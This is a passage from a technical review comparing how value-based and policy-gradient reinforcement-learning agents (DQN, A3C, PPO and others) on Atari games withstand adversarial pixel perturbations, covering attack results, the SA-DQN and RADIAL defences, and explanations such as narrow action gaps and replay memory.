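TRPO and PPO look much sturdier than DQN and A3C under PA-AD, but much weaker under AdvRL-GAN. These results reflect the attacks as well as the agents, because learned attacks depend on their settings and may fail against some victims more than others. A study that used only one of these attacks could have concluded that limiting the size of policy updates protects an agent (PA-AD) or makes it more vulnerable (AdvRL-GAN).

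On Pong, the lowest listed returns are −21.00 for DQN, −20.61 for A3C, −20.48 for TRPO and −20.12 for PPO, so the attacks can make every agent lose nearly every point. The attacks may have had different budgets, but none of the four algorithms appears robust at these perturbation sizes.

### Attacks computed on another network

He et al. also ran transfer attacks, computing the perturbations on stand-in agents trained with A2C, ACER or ACKTR. Like A3C, these algorithms learn both a policy and a value estimate. The stand-ins had different network architectures from the targets. Huang et al. had not tried transfer between architectures.

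The effect of FGSM then depended heavily on the game:

| Game | DQN | A3C | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 66.7% | 68.7% | 68.9% | 69.5% |
| Chopper Command | 43.3% | 42.7% | 39.4% | 40.0% |
| Pong | 3.6% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

On Pong, the transferred perturbations barely lowered the return. DQN lost about 1.5 points and the others about 0.75, while DQN's return had a spread of 1.31 even without an attack. Huang and colleagues had found that transferred attacks lowered the return significantly in most games, but their stand-in models had the same architecture as the target. Using a different architecture may explain the weaker transfer on Pong, though it evidently didn't prevent large losses on Breakout.

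DQN again lost the smallest share on Breakout and the largest on Chopper Command. The choice of stand-ins may have favoured DQN. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations transfer better between agents trained with the same algorithm, and all the stand-ins are more closely related to A3C than to DQN.

The transfer results for the remaining three games are unusable. On Qbert, every average in the transfer half of the table matches the white-box half to two decimal places. The same is true of A3C, TRPO and PPO on Seaquest and of nearly every figure for Space Invaders. These must be copying errors, because a separate comparison of two versions of the new attack gives different transfer results. For DQN on Qbert, for example, it lists 598.55, while the main table lists 50.56. That comparison confirms the white-box figures for the new attack, but it doesn't include FGSM, so FGSM's white-box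 figures can't be checked this way.

### When an attack seems to help PPO

A clean return close to zero can distort a ranking even more than a large budget does. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) presented a software library for testing attacks and defences, and used it on agents trained with DQN, PPO and SAC, a policy-learning method that also learns action values. Their two tasks were a driving simulator and LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft and sees eight numbers instead of an image, so this is not an Atari result.

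Each agent's score is its average return over attack budgets from 0 to 0.05, divided by its clean return, so a score of 1 means no damage. On LunarLander, DQN scored 0.79 under FGSM and 0.85 under PGD. PPO scored 1.28 and 1.43, as if the attacks had improved its play. Taken at face value, these scores would support the old claim that value-based agents are more fragile.

Mohan and colleagues warn against that reading, describing the PPO agent as playing near the level of chance and suggesting that small perturbations sometimes acted as helpful noise. The agent probably did much worse in testing than in training, where its best average over 200 episodes, 122.5 against DQN's 273.4, seems too high for near-chance play. One defence gave it a score of about −16.6. With a clean return of 122.5, that would mean losing some 2,000 points an episode in a game where the penalty for a crash is 100. A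 clean return near zero would explain the score more simply. If the agent averaged 10 points without an attack, a gain of only 4 points would produce a score of 1.4.

In the driving simulator, PPO scored exactly 1.000 under every attack, with or without any of six defences. Two of those defences cut SAC's score to less than a third. The PPO agent most likely took the same actions whatever it saw, which would explain why the attacks had no effect, although Mohan and colleagues don't suggest this. A weaker form of the same behaviour may have helped Tekgul and Marchal's PPO agent on Freeway.

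The Atari agents that He and colleagues attacked had high clean returns in most games, so this particular distortion doesn't explain their results.

### PPO on Pong at one grey level

In November 2025, Sun, Liu and colleagues, in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a PPO agent whose return on Pong averaged 21.0 over ten runs. PGD with a smaller budget of 1/255, or one grey level, reduced its return to −21.0 in every run. Tekgul and Marchal had shown only that PPO lost more than half of its return at that budget.

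The agent saw one frame, as in Kos and Song's test, instead of a stack of four. The smaller input should have made the attack harder, but the agent still failed.

The study gives no return for an undefended DQN agent under the same PGD attack on Pong, so its results don't show whether DQN or PPO is more robust to that attack. The study also introduces its own attack, which redraws frames with an image generator and can move the ball. It reduced both agents to −21.0 when it altered every frame. When only a quarter of the frames were altered, one version reduced DQN to −20.8 and PPO to −20.6. This attack has no fixed pixel budget, and both agents again scored too close to the minimum to show any difference in robustness.

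*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which compares A2C, PPO, DQN and a DQN variant on Breakout, has a better design for ranking algorithms. The experimenters trained ten agents with each algorithm and tested all of them after every million training steps. They changed the colours of the bricks and the score display instead of running a gradient attack, so their results don't measure the effect of FGSM. But repeating the experiment with FGSM at budgets of 0.001 and below would separate differences between algorithms from differences between training runs, which the 2026 four-algorithm results cannot do.

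## DQN and A3C agents trained to resist attack

At a budget of one grey level or more, ordinary agents of every kind often lose nearly all their score, which makes them hard to rank. Agents trained to resist attack keep enough of their score to be compared. They also provide another test of the 2017 ranking. If learning action values makes an agent fragile, a DQN agent should remain more vulnerable than an A3C agent after the same protective training.

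### SA-DQN and RADIAL

The obvious defence is to train on attacked frames, as Kos and Song did. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), Zhang, Chen and colleagues attacked half the frames while training DQN. The resulting Pong agent scored only 10.1 without an attack and still fell to −21 under PGD at 1/255.

They had more success with SA-DQN (SA stands for "state-adversarial"), which adds a penalty to DQN's loss when an allowed perturbation could change the agent's preferred action. For an input x with preferred action â, the penalty is

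max( max [Q(x′, a) − Q(x′, â)], −c ),

where the inner maximum runs over every input x′ within the budget and every action a other than â. If a rival action can overtake â anywhere within the budget, the bracket is positive and training pushes it down. The penalty stops falling once â leads by a small margin c everywhere. Since nobody can check every x′, one version of SA-DQN computes a ceiling for the bracket by replacing each rectifier with straight lines that enclose it. When the ceiling is below zero, no perturbation within the budget can change the action.

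At 1/255, this guarantee covered every action that SA-DQN took in 50 test episodes each of Pong and Freeway. Its worst-case return in those Pong episodes was therefore 21, which shows that a value-based agent can withstand attacks of this size. The guarantee covered 98 per cent of actions in BankHeist and just under half in RoadRunner, although even a 50-step attack did not lower the RoadRunner score.

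RADIAL can train both DQN and A3C agents. Oikarinen, Weng and Daniel (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, start from the range each pixel can take, x − ε to x + ε, and work out the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network could then produce, layer by layer. In the first layer, a unit's sum can move by at most ε times the sum of |w|, the same quantity that gives FGSM its power on a linear function. The last layer yields a lower and an upper bound for each Q-value or action probability. RADIAL computes a pessimistic loss from these bounds and mixes it with the ordinary one:

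κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (pessimistic loss).

For DQN, the pessimistic loss uses whichever bound on Q(s, a) violates the consistency rule more, and also penalises wide bounds on the other actions. For A3C, it uses the lowest possible probability of an action that turned out well and the highest possible probability of one that turned out badly. The bounds are always valid but can be much too wide, because they are calculated as if every unit could reach its extreme at once, and there may be no single perturbation that causes this.

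### The same attack on RADIAL-DQN and RADIAL-A3C

Before this training, both kinds of agent did badly under attack. Oikarinen and colleagues gave their DQN and A3C agents the same network. Under a 30-step attack at 1/255, DQN scored −21 on Pong and 0 on BankHeist and RoadRunner. A3C scored −20.6 on Pong but kept 18 per cent of its return on BankHeist and 13 per cent on RoadRunner. Both agents played greedily, so sampling did not cause A3C's small advantage.

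The Maryland group's *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* later attacked RADIAL agents released by Oikarinen's group. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes at a budget of 3/255. "PGD" is a 30-step version of the 2017 attack, and "learned" is PA-AD.

| Game | Agent | Clean | Noise | PGD | PGD with momentum | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | RADIAL-DQN | 39,102 | 23,766 | 9,808 | 35,598 | 1,366 |
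| RoadRunner | RADIAL-A3C | 30,854 | 30,690 | 30,198 | 29,936 | 29,768 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL-DQN | 1,060 | 1,011 | 801 | 460 | 397 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL-A3C | 847 | 848 | 644 | 822 | 620 |

On RoadRunner, PGD reduced DQN's return by 75 per cent and A3C's by only 2 per cent. On BankHeist, it reduced both returns by 24 per cent. Both agents acted greedily in these tests too, so sampling actions can't explain the gap on RoadRunner.

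Much of that gap also appears under random noise of the same size, which cut DQN's return on RoadRunner by 39 per cent and A3C's by almost nothing. The DQN agent was therefore sensitive to disturbed input in general, as the Maryland group's ordinary DQN agent had been on Seaquest.

PGD with momentum harmed DQN less than noise did on RoadRunner, but more than plain PGD did on BankHeist. The learned attack was more consistent and produced the lowest return for all four agents. It cut DQN's return by 97 per cent on RoadRunner and 63 per cent on BankHeist, and A3C's by 4 and 27 per cent respectively.

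A3C's result on BankHeist is less certain than it appears in the table. Oikarinen and colleagues had reported a return of 827 for their RADIAL-A3C agent under a 30-step attack at the same budget, while the Maryland group measured 644. The lower figure may come from a different step size, but neither group explains the discrepancy.

The attack budget of 3/255 was also three times the 1/255 that both agents had trained to withstand. When the Maryland group attacked them at 1/255, none of its attacks reduced either agent's return by more than 7 per cent. The results at 3/255 therefore show how far the protection extends beyond the budget used in training. A3C may have had an advantage at 3/255 because its RADIAL training lasted 10 million steps, compared with 4.5 million for DQN.

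Both agents had an easier task than those in most of the earlier comparisons. They saw a single frame of 80 by 80 pixels, less than a quarter of the usual input. A smaller input weakens the attack and makes the bounds easier to tighten. Their returns can't be compared directly with those of agents that saw four frames.

### A revised loss changes the ranking

The RADIAL agents that the Maryland group attacked seem to come from the first version of the method, because their clean returns closely match those Oikarinen and colleagues published in 2020. A revised version followed in 2021 with a different pessimistic loss. For the action a that the agent took, and each other action b, the new loss adds

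D · max(0, U(b) − L(a) + D/2).

Here D is the amount by which a's Q-value exceeds b's on the clean input (or zero if it doesn't), U(b) is the highest value b could reach under attack, and L(a) is the lowest a could reach. The loss is zero once L(a) exceeds U(b) by at least D/2. Near-ties get little weight in the loss, which is reasonable because swapping two actions of nearly equal value loses the agent little reward. The first version's loss for DQN narrowed the ranges of possible Q-values without requiring this separation. The A3C version applies the same idea to the policy's outputs.

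Oikarinen and colleagues tested the revised agents with PGD attacks that changed each pixel by up to five grey levels, and averaged the scores over 20 episodes. Both agents kept a perfect score of 21 on Pong at every attack strength tested. The table shows results for the other two games on which they trained agents with both algorithms.

| Game | Agent | Clean | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
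| BankHeist | RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL-A3C | 1,037 | 975 | 949 | 712 |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL-A3C | 34,825 | 31,960 | 29,920 | 31,545 |

DQN was now more robust than A3C on BankHeist at every budget. On RoadRunner at 3/255, the new DQN agent lost 11 per cent of its return, compared with three quarters for the earlier DQN agent and 14 per cent for the new A3C agent. A3C did better only at 5/255, where it lost 9 per cent and DQN lost 46 per cent.

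Oikarinen and colleagues also retested the first version's loss. On RoadRunner, the choice of loss mattered far more for DQN than for A3C. With the old loss, DQN scored 0 at 3/255 and A3C scored 28,690. The large gap the Maryland group found on RoadRunner may therefore come mainly from a loss that suited DQN badly rather than from a lasting weakness of value-based agents. The learned attack could still find flaws in the revised DQN agent that PGD missed, as it did in the earlier one.

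The revised test is also confounded, because the two algorithms no longer shared a network. DQN used three convolutional layers, while A3C used four, each followed by max pooling, which keeps only the largest of a group of neighbouring values. The change seems to have mattered even without protective training. At 1/255 on Pong, the ordinary A3C agent scored −20.6 in 2020 and 21 in 2021. The learning rate, entropy bonus and number of training steps were the same, and the main recorded changes were the network and a slightly larger input. Either the new network resisted the attack or its gradients were a poor guide for the attacker. Either way, changing the network within one algorithm shifted the result by almost the whole Pong scale, more than most of the differences between algorithms that other studies found.

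The SA penalty allows another comparison, on BankHeist. At 1/255, PGD lowered SA-DQN's return only from 1,237 to 1,235, and the learned attack did not lower it at all. The Maryland group also applied the penalty to A2C, and that agent's return fell from 1,029 to 902 under the 2017 attack and to 836 under the learned one. SA-DQN looks more robust here, but it saw one frame and had six actions, while the A2C agent saw four frames and had all 18 actions. The Maryland group noted that these simplifications can make robust training easier.

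### SA-DQN beyond one grey level

Tekgul and Marchal tested SA-DQN agents released by Zhang's group at budgets well above the 1/255 (about 0.004) used in training. On Pong, the agent kept its full score of 21 at a budget of 0.01 under FGSM and under all four attacks that reuse one pattern. At 0.02, its score fell to −14.6 under FGSM and to between −20.5 and −21 under the other four.

Oikarinen and colleagues found the same sudden collapse with PGD. SA-DQN scored 21 on Pong at 3/255 (0.012) and −19.75 at 5/255 (0.020). Two groups using different attacks thus agree that its protection fails between 3/255 and 5/255. Oikarinen and colleagues' revised RADIAL-DQN agent, also trained at 1/255, still scored 21 at 5/255, so the limit comes from SA-DQN's training and doesn't apply to value-based agents in general.

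On Freeway, Tekgul and Marchal's SA-DQN agent withstood larger perturbations. It scored 30 without an attack, at least 29.4 at 0.02, and about 21 at 0.05. An agent may be able to score about 21 just by always moving forward. A RADIAL-DQN agent trained with the first version's loss scored 21.75 on Freeway at every budget from 0 to 5/255, as it would if it ignored the cars. The SA-DQN agent may have played similarly at 0.05, but Tekgul and Marchal do not describe its behaviour.

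### The cost in clean score

Training an agent to resist attacks can make it hardly react to the screen. When Oikarinen and colleagues required too wide a separation between actions, their RADIAL-DQN agent scored exactly 4,870 on RoadRunner at every attack budget, about a ninth of its usual clean return. They thought it had collapsed to a simple policy.

RADIAL-A3C did not collapse in this way, but its clean returns on BankHeist and RoadRunner were lower than RADIAL-DQN's in both versions. In the 2020 version, protective training reduced A3C's clean return by about a fifth on each game, while DQN's clean returns rose. The revised version reduced A3C's clean return by only 7 per cent on BankHeist and did not reduce it on RoadRunner, so most of A3C's remaining deficit predated the protective training. The lower clean score also affects which agent is preferable under attack. In the Maryland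 group's PGD test at 3/255, RADIAL-A3C scored three times as many points as RADIAL-DQN on RoadRunner but fewer on BankHeist.

Training to resist attack has reduced the normal performance of policy-gradient agents much more on simulated robots. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, compared ordinary policies with policies trained to do well against the strongest attacker. The protected policies lost a much smaller share of their return under attack, but their returns without an attack were 32 to 72 per cent lower. Li and colleagues argue that the best robust policy and the best ordinary policy can be the same, but that a strong attacker creates many mediocre solutions where learning gets stuck. They did not test value-based agents or Atari games, so it is unclear whether this explains A3C's drop in performance.

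Protection against tiny pixel changes may not carry over to larger, more natural ones. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) compares ordinary value-based agents with ones trained with SA-DQN and RADIAL. The ordinary agents held up better against image rotation, compression artefacts, and changes in brightness or contrast.

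## Why value-based and policy-gradient agents differ

Where DQN's score fell more than A3C's or A2C's, the agents differed in several ways, any of which could explain the larger drop. Their networks were trained with different loss functions and on different screens, the agents chose their actions differently, and the attack may have suited one better than the other.

### Small gaps between action values

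*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* gives the most detailed explanation, which concerns DQN's loss. An image classifier usually trains on the cross-entropy, −log p(correct label), which keeps falling as the correct label's score pulls further ahead, so training pushes the scores apart. DQN's loss only measures how far the Q-values violate the consistency rule. If two actions are truly worth 1.00 and 0.98, the loss is lowest when the network outputs those values, and a wider gap counts as an error.

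Action gaps can be very small in Atari games. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that a double DQN agent on Seaquest had an average action gap of about 0.04, while the states it visited had an average value of about 15. Each decision lasts only a fifteenth of a second, and the agent can usually recover from a poor one. A mistake that delays all later rewards by one decision lowers the value by a fraction 1 − γ, which is 0.15 for a value of 15 and a γ of 0.99. A mistake that causes no delay lowers it by even less.

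Write Δ for the action gap at some input and gᵢ for its derivative with respect to the i-th input number. With two actions, an FGSM step narrows the gap by about ε · Σ|gᵢ|, so the greedy choice flips when

ε > Δ / Σ|gᵢ|.

Suppose the gap is 0.02 and the derivatives have an average size of 0.001. Over 28,224 input numbers they add up to 28.2, so a budget of 0.001 shifts the gap by 0.028. The best action's lead of 0.02 becomes a deficit of 0.008, and the agent takes the other action. A budget of 0.00071 would be enough to bring the two actions level. If the gap were 0.04, the attacker would need 0.0014. (The gradient in this example is an illustration, not a measurement.)

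A narrow gap alone doesn't make an agent fragile. Multiplying every Q-value by 100 makes both the gap and the derivatives 100 times as large, so the budget needed to flip the action stays the same. The Maryland group dealt with this by assuming that a DQN network and a classifier are about equally sensitive to changes in their inputs.

Explaining why A3C might be sturdier requires the same assumption. A3C's training does push apart its logits, the raw action scores before the softmax. If the action values stay fixed and the entropy bonus has weight β, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/β), so the logits of two actions differ by ΔQ/β, where ΔQ is the gap between their values. At the weight of 0.01 that Huang and colleagues used, a value gap of 0.02 becomes a logit gap of 2. Real training only approximates this policy, and the wider gap protects the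 agent only if the logits' derivatives don't grow by the same factor.

The gaps between a policy's action probabilities can also be too narrow. *Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a defence that trains a student network to copy a trained teacher while widening the gap between the probability of the teacher's action and those of the other actions. This training needs no attacked frames.

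### A DQN agent and a picture classifier

To support their argument, the Maryland group compared a DQN agent for Pong with a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The two networks had similar layers, and both received pixel values divided by 255. For each input, the group picked a random output other than the network's highest-scoring one, then used 100 steps of PGD to try to make the network choose it. At a budget of 0.005, the attack succeeded in 100 per cent of attempts against the DQN agent and 15 per cent against the classifier.

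The training loss may not be the only cause of this difference. A CIFAR-10 photograph contains 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), while a stack of Atari frames contains 28,224. Unless the group enlarged the photographs, the attacker could change about nine times as many numbers in Pong, and a calculated step has more effect on a larger input. Pong also has duplicate actions, which should have almost equal Q-values. If its six actions form three such pairs, a randomly chosen target had a one-in-five chance of being nearly tied with the preferred action before the attack.

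The test also did not include any policy-gradient agents. PPO's actions may be harder to control than DQN's, since davide97l's one-step attack on PPO never forced a chosen action on more than 80 per cent of inputs, even at twice the budget. But that attack is weaker than the 100-step attack on DQN, and the two projects trained their agents separately.

The Maryland group suggested that small networks are a second reason why agents are more fragile than classifiers. DQN's usual network has three convolutional layers, while modern image classifiers may have a hundred layers. Network size can't explain a difference between DQN and A2C, because the group gave both the same hidden layers.

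### How small mistakes lose a game

An attack can ruin the agent's score even though the second-best action is worse by only 0.04 out of 15. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then playing as well as possible, so the gap measures the loss from one mistake followed by good play. The attacker forces a new mistake at every step.

If the values are exact, the total loss is the discounted sum of the individual prices:

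V\*(s₀) − V′(s₀) = average of Σ γ^t · [V\*(s_t) − Q\*(s_t, a_t)].

Here V\* and Q\* are the values under optimal play, V′ is the value under attack, and the average is over the games that the attacked agent plays. If every decision loses 0.04 and γ is 0.99, the total loss is 0.04/0.01 = 4, more than a quarter of a value of 15. The actual loss can be much larger, because the attack leads the agent into states where mistakes reduce the value more.

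In Pong, suppose the ball will arrive in 20 decisions and the paddle needs five moves to meet it. The agent can stand still for 15 decisions and still reach the ball, so the early gaps in value between actions are close to zero. After that, one more wasted decision loses the point. An attack that works at every step uses up the spare time and then causes the miss.

### Widening the gaps on purpose

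Some defences deliberately change the gaps between action values, so they partly test this explanation. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, SA-DQN's training requires the best action's Q-value to exceed the others by 1, even where the true gap is much smaller. To do this, the network has to raise the best action's value and lower the others. In an episode of Freeway, its Q-values were consistently too high.

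The revised RADIAL-DQN loss requires only half the existing gap. The table shows the BankHeist scores for this setting and for a quarter and three quarters of the gap.

| Required lead, as a share of the gap | Clean | PGD at 1/255 | PGD at 3/255 | PGD at 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1,348 | 1,215 | 1,257 | 1,114 |
| 0.5 | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 |
| 0.75 | 896 | 896 | 896 | 896 |

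Halving the required lead barely changed the agent's clean score, but an attack of size 1/255 then reduced that score by 10 per cent. The same attack did not reduce the default agent's score. This supports the action-gap explanation, although the training loss also changes how steeply the network's output varies with its input. The agent with the largest lead had identical scores, which suggests that it had fallen into a fixed routine.

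### Learning from moving estimates

The way DQN learns could also make its network fragile. It uses temporal-difference learning, which corrects each value towards an estimate based on the value of the next state. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) showed in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that this process fits abrupt differences in value between successive states first and smooth trends last.

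They proved it for a simple table of values under a fixed policy. The error in the table is a sum of patterns, each with a number λ between −1 and 1. A pattern with λ = 1 is the same in every state, while one with λ = −1 flips its sign from each state to the next. During training, each pattern's error shrinks in proportion to

exp(−t(1 − γλ)).

If γ is 0.99, the constant pattern disappears at a rate of 0.01 and the alternating one, which is the most jagged, at 1.99, about 200 times as fast. Lyle and colleagues argue that a neural network forced to fit jagged targets early in training learns to treat similar states separately, much as a lookup table would.

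The researchers measured how widely an update spreads by updating a network on one state and checking how its values for other states changed. In Atari games with frequent rewards, updates spread less widely after DQN training than in a network with random weights. The researchers also tested policy-gradient agents on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. At least early in training, updates spread less in a network that learned only values than in the networks that learned a policy.

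Lyle and colleagues came closer to testing robustness in an experiment on four Atari games. They trained new networks to imitate fully trained Q-networks, using the original agents' stored play. Some copies learned the original's Q-values for all actions, and others learned only which action the original took. They then added Gaussian noise to the input and checked whether each network still chose the same action. Both kinds of copy changed their action less often than the original did, and the action copies changed theirs least often. The action copies also matched or nearly matched the original's score in three of the four games.

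The value copies were trained to reproduce the original's Q-values, so their action gaps should have been about the same. Yet noise changed their choices less often, which suggests that narrow gaps are not the only cause of the original's fragility. Learning from targets that kept changing was probably another. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), which also reports the experiment, gives a reason to expect action copies to do better: Q-values change abruptly between states, so they are harder to learn smoothly.

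The test used random noise and counted changed actions, so the copies might still fail under FGSM. The explanation also applies partly to policy-gradient agents, because training their value estimate can affect the features the policy uses.

### Greedy and sampled choice

The two kinds of agent also differ in how they turn scores into actions. A greedy agent always takes the highest-scoring action, so an attack doesn't change its choice until another action scores higher. An agent that samples its actions changes its behavior gradually. With two actions, for example, an attack that cuts the preferred action's logit lead from 2 to 1.5 lowers that action's probability only from 0.88 to 0.82. The table compares the two rules for a two-action policy whose preferred action is the correct one.

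| Logit lead of the right action | Greedy agent chooses it | Sampling agent chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 88% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 62% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 38% |
| −2 | 0% | 12% |

As long as the attack leaves the right action ranked first, a greedy agent always chooses it, while a sampling agent makes more mistakes as the attack gets stronger. Sampling helps only once the attack has pushed the right action into second place, and the benefit shrinks as the attack gets stronger still. This could make A3C look more robust than DQN against moderate attacks and equally weak against strong ones.

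Sampling can also help in theory. Zhang and colleagues proved that in some decision problems, a stochastic policy does better under the strongest possible attack than any deterministic policy. For example, suppose an agent in a corridor must turn left at the first junction and right at the second, and an attacker can make each junction look like the other. An agent that follows what it sees turns the wrong way at both junctions, and one that always turns left gets stuck at the second. An agent that picks a direction at random eventually gets through, because the attacker can't influence its choice.

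Attacking the same trained policy twice, once with sampled actions and once with greedy ones, would directly test whether sampling explains the difference between the agents. None of the Atari comparisons from 2017 to 2026 reports this test, although it needs no new training. The best available evidence is that some of Oikarinen and colleagues' A3C agents kept more of their score under attack than DQN did, even though both chose actions greedily, so sampling can't fully explain the difference.

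Testing a DQN agent with both greedy and sampled actions is harder, because its Q-values aren't probabilities. With two actions whose Q-values differ by 0.04, an agent sampling from a softmax at temperature 1 would choose the better action only 51 per cent of the time, so it would play almost at random even without an attack. At a temperature of 0.01, the figure would be 98 per cent. The result would therefore depend heavily on the temperature.

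### Attacks that fail on confident policies

FGSM may also make policy-gradient agents look sturdier than they are. For a policy with two actions, the gradient of the attacker's loss is

(1 − p) · ∇ₓ[z(b) − z(â)],

where p is the probability of the preferred action â, b is the other action, and z stands for the logits. When the policy is confident, 1 − p is tiny and so is the gradient. This alone doesn't weaken FGSM, which uses only the signs of the derivatives. At p = 0.9999, the derivatives are a ten-thousandth of their full size, but the step is the same.

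In 32-bit floating point, p rounds to exactly 1 once the logit lead passes about 17, as may have happened for PPO on Freeway. The attack then loses part or all of its gradient, depending on how the program computes the loss. Huang and colleagues describe no safeguard against this for A3C or TRPO.

The ratio of the Q-value gap to the entropy weight, ΔQ/β, gives a rough idea of when the gradient might be lost. With an entropy weight of 0.01, the average Seaquest gap of 0.04 corresponds to a logit lead of 4 and a probability of 0.98, where FGSM works normally. In a state where a mistake loses a whole point, the lead could in theory reach 100. Real policies may stop well short of that, but any loss of gradient would tend to occur when an attack could do the most harm.

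FGSM may also understate DQN's fragility. When the gaps between Q-values are around 0.04, a softmax at temperature 1 gives all actions nearly equal probability, so the attack's gradient weights all the alternatives about equally instead of concentrating on the second-best action.

Existing checks only partly settle whether vanishing gradients explain the difference between DQN and A2C. FGSM took at least a third of the A2C agents' returns in every game the Maryland group tested, so the gradients can't have vanished most of the time. The group's ten-step attack narrowed the difference on Pong and Alien, but where the gradient is exactly zero, an attack that starts from the original frame never changes it, however many steps it takes. Starting from a slightly randomised frame or attacking the logits directly might help.

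Lin and colleagues' comparison comes closest to testing whether vanishing gradients explain the difference between DQN and A3C, because the Carlini and Wagner attack they used normally works on logits. DQN still did worse than A3C in most games, so vanishing gradients probably don't account for the whole difference. The exception was Pong, where missing a single ball loses a point and a trained policy may be very confident as the ball arrives. A3C's advantage on Pong disappeared under the logit attack, as it should have if vanishing gradients had protected A3C from FGSM in the other 2017 comparison, but the two studies differed in too many other ways to confirm this.

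FGSM can also fall short because it optimizes the wrong objective. The Maryland group tried a ten-step attack that moves the action probabilities as far as possible from their original values. On Seaquest, the A2C agent scored 46 under this attack and 356 under FGSM at the same budget. On Pong, however, FGSM was more damaging, with A2C scoring −4 under FGSM and 18 under the ten-step attack.

Another ten-step attack steers DQN towards the action with the lowest Q-value. It reduced DQN's return on RoadRunner to 5,765, compared with 17,012 under FGSM, but did less damage than FGSM in the other six games. Some value-based and some policy-gradient agents were therefore more fragile than the FGSM results suggested.

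### Stronger players

A3C generally plays Atari games better than DQN, and Lin and colleagues suggested that stronger agents may also be more robust. They compared this to a 2016 image-recognition study by Rozsa, Günther and Boult, in which more accurate classifiers tended to resist attacks better.

The 2021 results are evidence against this as a general rule. On Seaquest and RoadRunner, the Maryland group's DQN agents outscored its A2C agents, yet FGSM cut their return by more than 60 per cent with much smaller perturbation budgets than those used against A2C. On RoadRunner, the learned attack reduced DQN's return to zero, so the higher-scoring agent can't have been the more robust one there.

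Skill also does not explain differences between agents that play equally well, such as the group's DQN and A2C agents on Pong and Alien. In the 2026 test on Breakout, PPO's clean return was 20 per cent higher than DQN's, but both agents lost about 90 per cent of their clean return under attack.

A better test would compare agents that learned with the same algorithm but reached different skill levels, such as the A3C agents that Huang and colleagues trained on Seaquest but mostly did not attack.

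### What the agents learn to look at

Huang and colleagues raised the possibility in 2017 that agents may also differ because they have learned to rely on different parts of the screen. The agents in their study were trained unequally, which could have added to such differences.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) measured what A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN agents attend to. QR-DQN is a variant of DQN that predicts a range of possible returns for each action instead of a single average. Working backward from the network's output, the researchers divided it among the units in each earlier layer according to their contributions, until every pixel had a share. They then added up the shares of the pixels in each object, such as the ball or the paddle, and averaged the totals over 50 inputs.

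In Breakout, agents trained with DQN, QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all soon shifted attention from the bricks and the score display towards the ball and the paddle. The DQN and QR-DQN agents later shifted back towards the bricks, which eventually received about 60 per cent of their attention, compared with about 20 per cent for the A2C and PPO agents.

Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN lost almost their entire score, while A2C and PPO played about as well as before. As a control, they recoloured a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks, and this had no measurable effect on any algorithm.

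These results also test the skill hypothesis. QR-DQN reached a clean score of about 400, the same as A2C and PPO, while ordinary DQN reached only about 200. QR-DQN still failed as badly as DQN when the bricks changed colour, so poor play can't explain its weakness.

Attention patterns also differed more between the four algorithms than within them in each of Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, with a p-value of 0.01, the lowest possible in a test with 99 random reshufflings. But the recolouring test covered only Breakout, so it's unclear whether the patterns in the other games affect robustness.

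The researchers suspected that DQN's replay memory made it focus on the bricks. A large memory keeps old transitions and lets the network learn from the same rare arrangement of bricks many times, whereas A2C and PPO learn from recent play. To test this, they trained DQN and QR-DQN agents with memories of 100, 1,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 transitions, using three agents for each size.

With larger replay memories, attention to the bricks rose from about 25 to 60 per cent. DQN agents with smaller memories coped better with the recoloured bricks, even when their clean scores were similar. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, so memory size isn't the only cause. But all the DQN agents learned action values with the same kind of loss and chose their actions in the same way, so at least for this kind of change, some of DQN's fragility comes from its training data rather than from learning action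 values itself.

Recolouring changes one part of the screen a lot and FGSM changes the whole screen slightly, but an agent's weaknesses to the two could be related. The bricks cover far more pixels than the ball, so a network that relies on them may have sizeable derivatives at more pixels, which would increase the sum Σ|gᵢ| that FGSM exploits. Running FGSM on the DQN agents with small and large memories would test this, because they use the same network and both choose actions greedily.

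## Which games lost most

The same attack can do much more damage in one game than in another. In 2021, the Maryland group's DQN agent for Pong went from winning to losing at a budget of 0.0002, while the group's DQN agent for Boxing kept more than half of its points at the larger budget of 0.001. Comparing losses across games requires a common scale, because a point in Pong is not worth the same as a point in Seaquest.

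### A loss measured against random play

*Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) describes the usual way to put Atari scores on one scale: subtract a base score from the agent's score, then divide by the distance between the base and a reference score. With random play as the base and the agent's own clean return as the reference, the result is the share of the agent's skill that survives an attack. The rest is the normalised loss:

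normalised loss = (clean return − attacked return) / (clean return − random return).

A loss of 0 means no damage, and a loss of 100 per cent means that the agent does no better than random play.

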